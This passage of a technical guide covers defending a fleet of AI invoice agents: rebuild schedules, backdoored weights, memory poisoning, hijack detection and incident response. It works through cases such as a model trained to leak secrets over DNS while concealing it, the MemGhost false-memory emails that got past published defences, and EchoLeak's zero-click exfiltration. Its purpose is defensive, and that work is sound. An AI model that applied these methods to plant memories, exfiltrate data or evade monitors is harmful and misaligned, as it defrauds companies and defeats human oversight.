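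Random intervals increase the hijacked share when hijackings arrive at random. The share becomes *rT*/(1 + *rT*), where *T* is now the average interval. With an average of one rebuild a day, that is 3.2 percent, about twice the share under a regular schedule, because the occasional long intervals give an attacker more time. In van Dijk and colleagues' experiments, the defender did better by waiting a fixed time plus a random delay after each rebuild.

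### Cost, downtime and disposable machines

If a rebuild takes two minutes, daily rebuilds take up 0.1 percent of an instance's time, hourly rebuilds 3.3 percent, and rebuilds every ten minutes 20 percent. To keep 200 instances working with hourly rebuilds, the company would need about seven spares.

The best interval balances the cost of rebuilding against the cost of being hijacked. If each rebuild costs *C* dollars and each hijacked day costs *L* dollars, the total daily cost per instance is about *C*/*T* + *LrT*/2. This is lowest when

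*T* = √(2*C* / (*Lr*)).

For example, if a rebuild costs 50 cents, each day of hijacking costs $5,000 and a hijacking happens every 30 days, the best interval is just under two hours. The best interval grows with the square root of the rebuild cost, so a rebuild that costs four times as much only doubles it. A company can therefore choose a reasonable schedule even if its estimates are rough.

If each instance had its own copy of the weights, every rebuild would be slow, because a 3.6-terabyte model takes six minutes to load at 10 gigabytes per second. If the instances call a shared model server instead, a rebuild only has to replace the harness, the tools and the settings. The company can verify and reinstall the server less often.

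The shortest practical interval is a single task. The company can start a disposable container or virtual machine for each email and delete it afterwards. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, a laboratory study of malicious model weights, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) ran every training example in its own disposable container. They describe running an agent's tools in containers or small virtual machines as the standard protection against a model that its users don't fully trust.

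If each of the 200 instances handles 100 emails a day, the company needs 20,000 disposable environments daily. At two seconds per start, each instance spends a little over three minutes a day starting them. Deleting the container after each email ends any hijacking the email caused, unless the attacker has escaped to the host machine. The hosts therefore need scheduled rebuilds too.

Disposable environments suit the invoice agent because it already clears its context after each email. A coding agent reset halfway through a two-day task would lose much of what it had worked out. It could save its conclusions and read them back after the reset, but an attacker may have influenced those too.

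### Damage that a rebuild comes too late to prevent

A rebuild interrupts an attack only if the attack is still going on. If hijackings are rare and an attacker needs *m* minutes to finish, the chance that a scheduled rebuild comes in time is about *m* divided by the number of minutes between rebuilds. For a theft that takes five minutes, the chance is 0.3 percent with daily rebuilds, 8 percent with hourly ones and 50 percent with rebuilds every ten minutes. Filing a false payment takes seconds, so the company has to rely on its payment rules to prevent false payments.

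Scheduled rebuilds work better against slow attacks. An attacker may want to read the accounts department's emails for weeks, wait for a large invoice, or move gradually into the rest of the company's network. With hourly rebuilds, they would have to break in again every hour, which would give the company more chances to notice.

Scheduled rebuilds also do little if the new instance reads the same hostile email. Suppose the instances mark emails as finished, and a hijacked one leaves the attacker's email in the queue. If the new instance opens that email five minutes after each daily rebuild, the attacker controls the agent more than 99 percent of the time. The harness should therefore record which emails it has handed out. When a rebuild interrupts an instance, the harness can send the unfinished email to an employee instead of to the next instance. Saved notes can reinfect a new instance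 in the same way.

A rebuild makes stolen credentials worthless, but it can't bring back other data that has left the company, including stolen weights.

### Harmful behaviour in the weights

If the weights in the clean image are malicious, every rebuild restores the attack. Haryati and Zychlinski made such weights from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They trained it to look for a command-line tool at the start of each conversation and, if it found one, to read a secret from its environment and send it out. The model then answered the user normally without mentioning what it had done.

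The secret leaked through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses. Many sandboxes leave DNS open even if they block other connections. In one test, everything except DNS was blocked, and the secret still got out. Instructions not to leak it had no effect in any of 20 trials. The altered model also solved all 12 ordinary test tasks, while the original solved 11, so users would have had little reason to suspect it.

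The attack came with the weights, so filtering emails would not help. More frequent rebuilds could make things worse, because the model acts once per conversation and each rebuild starts a new one. The invoice agent clears its context after each email, so such a model could act 20,000 times a day there, whatever the rebuild schedule.

The study covers only one model family at one size, and the researchers had trained the model to look for a secret with a known name. Still, the training took about three hours on a single workstation. They recommend several defences:

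- Use weights with a developer's signature and a documented origin, including for fine-tuned versions and add-ons.
- Test the model with the tools it will have in use, because this one behaved normally in a plain chat.
- Keep real secrets out of the agent's environment.
- Plant decoy secrets that trigger an alarm when someone uses them.
- Restrict DNS to approved names, and have someone monitor the refused requests.

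In a test of the DNS restriction, the model still tried to send the secret, but nothing left the network, and the refused requests showed up in the log.

Someone can also hide ordinary malware in a model's weights without changing the model's behaviour. A small program then extracts the malware when the model loads. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) tests a countermeasure that shuffles the weights so that this program can no longer find the pieces of malware.

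The shuffling works because a model has many equivalent arrangements. In a simple two-layer network, the first layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*₁, a function *f* acts on each resulting number separately, and the second layer multiplies the results by *W*₂. If a matrix *P* reorders the rows of *W*₁, and its transpose *P*ᵀ reorders the columns of *W*₂ to match, the output stays the same:

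*W*₂*P*ᵀ *f*(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*).

Wood and Stringer combine reorderings like this one with another that spans the entire model, so that every weight moves. An earlier shuffling method did not move the weights that represent the vocabulary, and in tests on the small model TinyLlama it never removed malware hidden in them. The new method removed hidden malware in all 100 trials for each hiding technique and each part of the model they tested.

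In exact arithmetic, shuffling would not affect the model's answers, but computers round numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. On three models, the most likely next token stayed the same at 97 to 99 percent of positions. On TinyLlama, the change was smaller than that from storing each weight in eight bits, which many users accept. A company should still repeat its own tests after shuffling. The trials covered only known hiding techniques, so they don't show whether an attacker could design one that survives shuffling.

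Shuffling preserves the model's behaviour, so it would not remove a behaviour that someone had trained into the weights, such as Haryati and Zychlinski's. It also changes the file's hash, so a company that uses it should check the developer's signature on the original weights, shuffle them, test the result, and only then sign its own clean image.

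## Memory and context shared between agents

A rebuild also removes everything the instance has learned. The invoice agent can do without its old contexts, because each invoice is a separate task, but the supplier notes are harder to give up. Without a note that one supplier splits its orders across several invoices, for example, the agent could send every second invoice from that supplier to a clerk. The company therefore stores the notes outside the instances, where they survive every rebuild along with any false notes an attacker has added.

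### The conflict between isolation and memory

Isolation removes channels between instances, and rebuilding removes state, the information an instance carries from one task to the next. But memory that survives a rebuild is useful only if it changes how later sessions act, and the company can delete any other memory without loss. If the useful memory depends on untrusted text, the author of that text can influence those later actions.

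Most of the invoice agent's information about suppliers' habits comes from their emails, so it can't avoid this by learning only from trusted text. Its designers can only weaken the two links, by limiting what an email can add to *M* and which actions can depend on *M*.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents with persistent memory did better on long tasks when they saved and retrieved memories more aggressively, but that this also gave attackers more opportunities. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered memory poisoning.

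### What an agent loses without memory

*RPMem* (2026) measured the benefit of memory by comparing its own memory method with giving the model no history and with putting the whole history into the context. On PERMA, a benchmark of memory across sessions, the method raised overall accuracy by 5.95 to 20.41 percentage points over the better alternative, depending on which of five language models it used. Deleting the stored memory would therefore have lowered each model's accuracy by at least that much. However, the method stores memories as learned numbers, which an employee can't read or correct as they could a written note.

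An agent can score higher on questions about the past without acting any better, because it may still act on outdated memories. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark that checks the final state of a simulated world after the agent has acted. Its hard tier tests whether the agent uses the latest value of something that has changed. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) similarly judges memory by the results of professional tasks, and each harness selects what to keep.

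The *RPMem* result doesn't show what 200 instances gain from one another's notes. The closest evidence is Hu and colleagues' software repair test, in which two agents fixed bugs only when they could exchange hints. But those agents were working on parts of a single task, which depend on each other much more than separate invoices do.

The company can measure the value of its own notes by processing a sample of old invoices with and without them. Suppose removing the notes raised the share of emails that need an employee from 5 to 8 percent. At 20,000 emails a day, employees would handle 600 more each day, which would take 30 hours at three minutes per email.

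### How a false memory outlives a rebuild

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile information into an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. A dishonest supplier could poison the invoice agent's notes as follows.

1. The supplier sends a real invoice. The email also claims that the purchasing department has agreed to pay for short deliveries in full and settle the difference later.
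2. Instance 37 reads the email and saves a note in its own words: "Short deliveries: pay in full, supplier credits the difference later."
3. The harness clears the context. That night the company rebuilds instance 37, but the note is in the shared store.
4. Three weeks later, the supplier delivers half an order and bills for all of it. Instance 112 handles the email, and the harness adds the note to its context.
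5. Instance 112 treats the note as company policy and drafts the full payment.

The payment may pass every rule except one that checks the delivery record. The second email doesn't need to contain anything suspicious.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning attacks into writing, retrieval and use. It notes that the software writing the memories may summarise or rewrite the hostile text, so the stored entry may not contain the original wording. A search of the notes for known attack phrases could therefore miss it. The summary also hides that the claim came from the supplier, unless the harness records the source separately.

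If *w*, *r* and *u* are the probabilities that the agent writes the false memory, retrieves it when it is relevant, and then acts on it, the attack succeeds on one later occasion with probability *wru*. Over *n* later occasions, the chance of at least one success is

*w*(1 − (1 − *ru*)^*n*),

if the occasions are independent. The attacker has to get the text into memory only once, and each later invoice gives it another chance to work.

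### Forcepoint's travel assistant

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Faizan, describes a 2026 demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant visits a web page about flight disruptions. Text on the page, hidden from human readers, names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact, and a month later it recommends the company to a user whose flight has been cancelled.

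The accompanying program is a simplified simulation with no language model. Fixed patterns extract the hidden sentence, and a few lines of code repeat it later. The program therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often the attack would work on a real agent.

Faizan proposes storing each memory with its source, its creation date, a field for whether a user has confirmed it, and a risk score. The score rises if the text contains a request for the agent to remember something for the future, introduces an unknown contact, contradicts an existing memory, or concerns a sensitive subject such as banking details. The software can then reject a risky entry or hold it until a user confirms it.

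The simulation uses cruder rules that would work badly for supplier notes. Each kind of suspicious word adds 25 points, a lack of confirmation adds 25, and the program blocks any memory that scores 50 or more. An unconfirmed note that "the vendor sends invoices as PDFs" would score 50 because it contains the word "vendor", while one that says "Pay this company in full before delivery" would score only 25 and be allowed.

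### One email, one false memory

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026), the most detailed test with real agents, studied how false memories can be planted in personal assistants that read their users' email and keep notes about them. One false memory was that the user's daily limit for sending money had risen to $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026).

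The attacker in this test could send one email and received no feedback. The researchers trained a model, MemGhost, to write such emails, using their own imitation of a personal assistant. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant saved the false memory, didn't reveal this to the user, and acted on the memory in a later session. The table gives the success rates on 56 new cases.

| Model | Assistant runs in the background | User sees the reply | User also asks what the assistant did |
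|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

The rates in the last column are low mainly because the assistant told the user about the change. GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory in 67.9 percent of those cases, and Sonnet 4.5 in 94.6 percent. A user who asks what happened can therefore often catch the attack, but they have to read the answer and correct the memory. The invoice agent works in the background with no user watching, so the first column applies to it. The harness, rather than the agent, should report every change to the notes, because a hijacked instance might leave some out.

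Handwritten emails that told the assistant to save something silently never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so testing only with such cruder attacks would have made both models look safer. MemGhost also often got past three published defences. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 92 percent of MemGhost's emails. A model trained with Meta-SecAlign to resist injections saved the false memory 49 percent of the time. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of an agent's actions, missed 93 percent of the attacks on one assistant and 40 percent on another.

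Storing memories in a searchable database instead of text files made little difference. With GPT-5.4 in the background, the attack still succeeded 85.7 percent of the time on two assistants.

The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many such emails a spam filter would stop. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one assistant with one user at a time and didn't track the memories over weeks of use.

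### Where the attack succeeds or fails

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the writing, retrieval and use of false memories separately. Its 700 test cases combined false memories with ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 200 of these, the false memory concerned the agent's actions, such as where to upload files. The attacker couldn't see the model's weights or its memory, and searched for one wording that would work in many documents.

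The table shows the results for these 200 cases when the model itself decided what to save. For the last two columns, the researchers placed false memories in the store and gave the agent related tasks.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Memory system retrieved it | Agent acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
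| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved these memories, but it usually acted on those already stored. A model's caution about saving memories therefore protects it much less when a less cautious model writes to the same store. At Sonnet's rates, a stored false memory would have a 92 percent chance of influencing at least one of three related tasks if the tasks were independent (1 − (1 − 0.94 × 0.60)^3). The real figure is probably lower.

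The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the false memories in a harness like ChatGPT's, but fewer in harnesses that presented documents and memory tools the way Claude or Gemini does. Marking outside text and instructing the models not to learn from it kept the saving rate at 3 percent or less on four of the six models, even when the attacker adapted to these defenses. On GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, adapted attacks still planted false preferences or beliefs in 26.4 and 56.4 percent of cases, respectively.

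For unrelated tasks, the memory system retrieved false memories about actions only 13 to 18 percent of the time. That low rate won't help the invoice agent much, because its harness fetches a supplier's notes whenever that supplier sends an email.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on public web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. These trials confirm that the attack works on real products, but they don't give a success rate for new attacks because they used only ones that had already worked.

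Some earlier success rates came from easier conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises the evaluation of one attack for relying largely on idealised or controlled settings. That attack reportedly planted its false memories more than 95 percent of the time and achieved its goal more than 70 percent of the time on most datasets. Newer tests deliver the hostile text more realistically, but they also use simulated users and tasks.

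### From one false note to 200 instances

How quickly a false note spreads depends on where the harness stores it. Suppose every instance reads a page of general advice in the shared store each time it handles an email. If each instance handles 100 emails in an eight-hour day, or about one every five minutes, a false note on that page reaches all 200 instances in about five minutes.

A note filed under one supplier spreads more slowly. If the harness assigns emails to instances at random, the expected number of instances that have read the note after *k* emails from that supplier is

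200 × (1 − (199/200)^*k*).

With 20 emails a day, about 19 instances have read the note after one day, and about 99 percent of instances have read it after 46 days. But the note affects every invoice from that supplier from the start, whichever instance handles it. The company's losses depend more on the number of affected invoices than on the number of instances that have read the note.

A hostile note can do much more damage if it makes the instances that read it write more hostile notes. The earlier calculation about rebuild schedules assumed that hostile text doesn't survive in saved notes. Suppose it does, and each hostile note is read *m* times during its lifetime, counting repeat readings by the same instance. If each reading produces another hostile note with probability *q*, the attack keeps spreading when *mq* is above one. A note that lasts 90 days and is read 20 times a day has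 an *m* of 1,800, so *q* would have to be below 1 in 1,800 for the attack to die out. More frequent rebuilds don't change *m* or *q*. The least-privilege rule that an instance may write only the current supplier's notes stops the attack from spreading between suppliers.

Two studies suggest that agents are poor judges of what other agents tell them. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories shifted their answers toward the attacker's goal 55 to 67 percent of the time. Memories from other agents or from tools did more damage than those from users. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes eight simulated worlds, each with ten agents that could talk to each other and keep memories for 16 days. At least one of the three kinds of attack succeeded in every world. Some agents warned their neighbours about malicious content but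 kept using it themselves, and some published false claims before checking them. In one case, agents used a malicious address from memory about 46 hours after the attack, so the address could have survived a daily rebuild.

The researchers built these worlds to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often false claims spread in ordinary use. A company also can't assume that its agents communicate only through the channels it gave them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an incident that July.

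### Six compromises

The company can restrict who writes the notes, what they may contain, who reads them and how long they last, rather than keep them all or delete them all.

| Design | What it blocks | What it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores for each user, supplier or trust level | False notes that affect other users or suppliers | Lessons that apply to several of them | An attacker poisons the store for their own user or supplier |
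| Provenance labels on each entry | Use of untrusted notes in sensitive actions | Useful notes that came from outside | Nearly everything ends up untrusted, or a rewritten note loses its label |
| Fixed fields instead of free text | Instructions and persuasive explanations | Anything that doesn't fit a field | A false value is one of the permitted values |
| Read-only shared knowledge with reviewed additions | Changes that nobody has checked | Speed, and employees' time | A reviewer approves a plausible falsehood |
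| Expiry dates | Old false notes | True notes that are still useful | An instance saves the note again before it expires |
| A log that allows a return to a chosen date | Permanent damage to the store | Good notes added after that date | Nobody knows which date is safe |

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defences against memory poisoning as an emerging area with limited dedicated work, so this comparison relies more on reasoning than on measured success rates.

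AWS recommends separate storage areas for sessions, users, customers and agents, along with integrity checks of their contents. These checks can detect an altered note, but not a false claim that an instance saved in the usual way. Separation between users wouldn't have stopped MemGhost either, because each attack targeted one user's assistant through that user's own inbox. Giving the invoice agent a separate store for each supplier would at least keep one supplier from influencing another's payments, but the company would then have to enter general lessons by hand, such as a warning about a new kind of invoice fraud.

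**Provenance labels.** A label that says only "trusted" or "untrusted" soon becomes useless if the software combines notes. Suppose 10 percent of notes are untrusted, and a summary is trusted only if everything in it is. A summary of ten randomly chosen notes has a 0.9^10, or 35 percent, chance of being trusted. A summary of ten such summaries depends on 100 notes, and its chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. The invoice agent's notes would all be untrusted from the start, because every context in which it writes a note already contains a supplier's email.

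Employees who see "untrusted" on every note will probably start to ignore the label, and a policy that enforces it strictly will block nearly everything. More specific labels avoid much of this. If a note is labelled with the supplier it came from, the policy can allow its use for that supplier's invoices and block it for everyone else's. When an instance reads an old note and saves a new version, the harness must copy the original source onto the new note. Otherwise, the claim will appear to come from the company's own agent.

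**Fixed fields.** Five fields with 16 permitted values each can hold at most 20 bits, far too little for a written instruction. But as with a quarantined model's short answers, a false value can still be harmful, so the designer has to consider what harm the worst permitted value in each field would cause. Some useful facts won't fit, for example that a supplier closes in August and its sister company answers queries until September.

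**Reviewed additions.** A reviewer can catch the claim about short deliveries by asking the purchasing department. Gradual changes are harder to notice. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks in which tests that checked each step separately could miss slow changes. A supplier might propose payment after 28 days instead of 30, then after 26, and so on until the company pays in advance. The review screen should show the original contract terms as well as the latest value.

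**Expiry dates.** A shorter lifetime reduces the number of invoices a false note can affect, but the instances have to relearn true facts more often. The lifetime should start from the date of the email that supports the note. If it restarted each time an instance saved the note, instances could keep a false note indefinitely by rereading and resaving it. An attacker can still send another email with the same claim, so expiry works best against attackers who get only one chance.

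To restore the shared memory to an earlier date, the company needs a log of every change, including the old values. Restoring all of it also removes everything true that the instances have learned since that date. If each entry records the email it came from, the company can instead remove only what one email added. Neither method reverses payments the agent has already made because of a false note.

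### Supplier knowledge that survives a daily rebuild

The invoice agent can combine these designs. In the version below, the company rebuilds every instance daily but keeps one record per supplier in a separate database. The fields and time limits are only examples.

| Information | Who can change it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Language and invoice layout, from fixed lists | An instance that is handling this supplier's email | 90 days after the last email that supports it |
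| Usual number of invoices per order | Ordinary code, from the company's payment records | Until the code recalculates it each night |
| Payment terms and rules for short deliveries | An employee, after checking the contract | Until the contract ends |
| Contact for queries | An employee | One year |
| Remarks in free text | An employee | One year |

Bank details stay in the company's payment records.

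The record and the instances go through the same cycle every day.

1. The harness adds the record of the supplier who sent the email to the context. The instance can't request any other record.
2. If the email suggests a change, the instance outputs the name of a field and a new value. The harness rejects values that aren't on the list or within the permitted range, and accepts at most three proposals per email.
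3. The harness applies changes to the language or layout immediately. It sends proposals about payment terms, short deliveries or contacts to an employee, along with the old value, the contract and the relevant passage from the email.
4. For each change, the harness logs the old and new values, the supplier, the email, the instance and the time. It also logs which version of the record each instance read. Instances can't edit this log.
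5. At its scheduled time, each instance goes through the usual rebuild. The supplier database stays where it is, and nothing from the old instance's context or working files reaches the new one.

In this version, even if instance 37 fully accepts the false claim about short deliveries, it can only propose a change, and an employee who checks the contract will find no such agreement. If the supplier's email hijacks the instance, the attacker can set the wrong language or layout for that supplier. The agent might then read the wrong number as the order number, which should make the order check fail and send the invoice to a clerk. This would waste time, but it wouldn't change the payment rules.

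Fixed fields also keep the review work manageable. If one email in ten produced a free-text note, employees would have 2,000 notes a day to check, which would take 33 hours at one minute each. If one email in 400 leads to a proposal about a sensitive field, they have 50 proposals a day to check, which takes less than an hour.

Suppose the company learns on Friday that an email it processed on Monday was hostile. If instances make 2,000 changes to the database each day, restoring Monday's version would discard about 8,000 changes. With the log, the company can start with the changes that instance 37 made between reading the email and its next rebuild. At one change for every ten emails, that is about ten changes. The log also shows which instances later read the false values, so employees know which payments to check.

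This design works because the company can list in advance most of what the agent needs to remember. A personal assistant's user can't do the same, because they may want it to remember almost anything. The assistant could still keep two stores, one for what the user has said directly and one for claims from emails and web pages. The harness would save those claims as quotations with their sources, and the assistant would need the user's confirmation before using one as the basis for an action that is hard to undo. For example, the assistant could remember that an email announced a higher transfer limit, but it would have to ask the user before relying on it to make a transfer.

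## Finding a hijacked agent and recovering from it

A change log helps the company trace a hostile email only after somebody has identified it as hostile. A hijacked instance may show no sign of the hijacking, because it signs requests with its own valid key and calls tools it is allowed to use. A false payment draft can therefore look exactly like a legitimate one.

### Why a hijacking can go unnoticed

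Attackers often let a hijacked system keep doing its normal work. In March 2026, attackers published altered versions of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the altered code stole credentials and then ran the usual scan, so users got the output they expected. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the attackers used compromised credentials to publish infected copies through Aqua's own build system.

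An attacker can also make a request look like the user's own. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the agent read the user's email. If the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, the agent would do this silently.

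When several agents work together, one of them can pass the attacker's request to the next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) points out that these systems trust each agent to report correctly on its own task, so a hijacked agent can make a hostile request appear legitimate.

### Evidence that the agent can't change

**Tool-call logs.** The harness or a proxy can record every tool call before it runs, with the time, the instance, the email, the arguments and the result. The log has to be on another machine, where the instance can't edit or delete entries. To make later changes visible, the logging software can store a hash *h* with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous hash:

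*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

If someone alters an old entry, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere else.

The Trivy attackers replaced old versions of a Trivy component and copied the original authors' names, dates and messages, so the project's history looked normal. Aqua lists signs of the forgery, including missing signatures and changes dated 2021 or 2022 that supposedly built on a change from March 2026.

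A log of tool calls doesn't show what a program does after a tool starts it, so the company also needs records from the operating system and the network.

**Decoy credentials.** A decoy credential is a fake key that no legitimate task would use. The company puts a different one in each instance's environment and sets an alarm that reports any attempt to log in with it and which instance it was given to. Decoys work well alongside a proxy that holds the real keys, because the instances then have no reason to use any key they find.

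A decoy key detects a theft only when the thief tries it, which may be weeks later or never. It also can't detect an attacker who files false payments with the ordinary payment tool. A decoy supplier in the order database can detect a little more, since no real email should lead an instance to look it up.

**Unexpected actions.** For each email, the invoice agent should open the attachments, look up an order and file at most one payment draft. Ordinary code can flag anything else, such as a request for another supplier's record. The least-privilege rules already block many of these calls, but the company should still investigate them, because an instance that hasn't been hijacked would rarely make them.

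This works less well for a general assistant, whose expected actions change with every request. It also misses attacks that follow the normal sequence, such as a forged invoice with a plausible amount.

### A worked example of false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if hijackings are rare. Suppose 2 of the 20,000 emails the company processes each day hijack an instance. A detector that catches 95 percent of the hijackings and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other emails would raise about 1.9 true alarms and 200 false ones each day, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

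In general, if *p* is the share of emails that hijack an instance (the base rate), *s* the share of hijackings the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest emails it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this formula to four detectors with invented accuracy figures.

| Detector | Hijackings caught | Honest emails flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
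|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 95% | 1% | 1.9 | 200 | 0.9% |
| A stricter one | 95% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| The first, confirmed by an independent second detector | 76% | 0.01% | 1.5 | 2 | 43% |
| Decoy credentials | 20% | 0.0001% | 0.4 | 0.02 | 95% |

Decoys miss most hijackings in this example, but an employee can take each decoy alarm seriously. The result for the pair of detectors holds only if their errors are independent. If unusual but legitimate invoices tend to trigger both detectors, the company will get more false alarms than the table shows.

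The base rate of hijackings matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If a hijacking happened only once every 100 days, the first detector would still raise 200 false alarms a day, or about 21,000 for every hijacking it caught.

The company can still use such a detector if responding to weak alarms takes little time. Rebuilding an instance takes two minutes in the earlier example, so 202 automatic rebuilds would take 0.4 percent of the instances' combined eight-hour day. If an employee spent three minutes on each alarm instead, that would take ten hours of staff time. The company could therefore rebuild the instance and hold its payment after any alarm. It would call an employee only for a decoy alarm or for several alarms about the same supplier, since those may all come from one injection.

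### The order of response

Suppose someone uses instance 37's decoy key. The company should respond in this order:

1. **Revoke the credentials.** Stopping the instance wouldn't affect a thief who has already copied its keys. With separate credentials, this affects no other instance.
2. **Stop the instance.** It may still be able to change files or mislead an employee without any credentials. Software outside the instance should pause it, because an ordinary shutdown erases the contents of its working memory.
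3. **Preserve its state.** The company copies the disk, working memory and context, and records the versions of the model, harness and supplier notes. A rebuild would destroy this evidence, and running the same email again may not reproduce the attack because a model's output can vary.
4. **Find the text that entered.** The log lists the emails the instance has read since its last rebuild. Employees remove the hostile one from the queue before another instance opens it.
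5. **Find every instance and note it reached.** Employees search the log for copies of the text, other emails from the same sender, notes based on them, and instances that read those notes.
6. **Restore.** The company rebuilds the affected instances from a clean image, removes the false notes and issues new credentials. If it did this earlier, an instance it had missed could write the false notes again.

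A script can carry out the first two steps within seconds. Those steps are also the easiest to undo after a false alarm, so the company can take them before it is certain.

Investigators should be careful about using another agent for the fourth and fifth steps, because the preserved context contains text that has already hijacked one instance. An agent that reads it should have no credentials and no way to send anything out.

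The Trivy attack shows what can happen if the first step is incomplete. Attackers obtained a privileged access token in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials around March 1 but missed some, which the attackers used to publish the infected versions on March 19. On March 22, after Aqua had contained that attack, the attackers published more infected files and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public.

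OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), a security advisory, adds that Aqua didn't revoke all the old credentials at the same time. An attacker with a still-valid token could have used it to steal the new credentials. The company should therefore revoke every exposed credential first and issue replacements only to rebuilt instances.

Common advice to "rotate" credentials does not distinguish between revoking the old ones and issuing new ones. After the LiteLLM attack described below, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told affected users to rotate their secrets first and then look for traces of the malware. Anyone who put the new secrets on a machine that was still infected risked having those stolen too. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) listed removing the malware before rotation, but anyone who followed that order left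 the stolen secrets usable for longer. Revoking the old secrets, then removing the malware, and then issuing new secrets avoids both problems.

### What the company can and can't restore

| Effect of the hijacking | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|
| Changed software or settings | Yes, from a clean image |
| False supplier notes | Yes, if the log records where each note came from |
| Stolen credentials | It can make them useless, but can't undo what the thief did with them |
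| Payment drafts that haven't gone out | Yes, by cancelling them |
| Completed payments | Only if a bank can stop the transfer or someone returns the money |
| Sent emails | No, but it can send a correction |
| Disclosed data | No, but it can warn the people affected |

Aqua could make its repositories private again, for example, but it couldn't retrieve any copies that people had made while they were public.

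The company can keep some actions reversible for longer by delaying them. If the payments system holds every payment until the day before it is due, employees have more time to discover a hijacking, and the delay often does little harm. Delays don't work as well for urgent emails, and they achieve nothing if nobody checks for hijackings in the meantime.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work emails and documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found it, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, presents their report. In general terms, the attack had four steps:

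1. The attacker sent an email with hidden aims to someone at the target company.
2. Copilot retrieved the email and placed it in the same context as the company's private data.
3. The injection made Copilot put private data into a web address.
4. A request to that address carried the data to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything.

Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past both Microsoft's injection classifier and a safeguard that removed links. Willison considers it another case of the lethal trifecta.

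Provenance labels could have stopped the third or fourth step by keeping private data out of addresses that lead outside the company. Narrower access to documents would have limited what Copilot could retrieve in the second step. Restrictions on outgoing connections could have stopped the fourth step, but only if none of the permitted addresses could forward the data. Separate credentials wouldn't have helped, because Copilot was using the victim's access. Scheduled rebuilds wouldn't have helped either, because a single answer was enough to leak the data and the email would still have been in the mailbox after a rebuild.

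Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers didn't access user data. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Microsoft has the relevant logs. If an attacker had succeeded, Microsoft could have repaired Copilot but couldn't have recovered the stolen data.

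### The backdoored LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is a software library that lets programs use models from many providers, so it could easily be part of an agent's harness. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two infected versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, without using prompt injection.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to the compromised Trivy scanner. They give three causes:

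- LiteLLM ran its tests, security scans and releases in one shared environment.
- That environment contained long-lived release credentials.
- LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy, meaning fixed the exact version, so its system ran an infected one.

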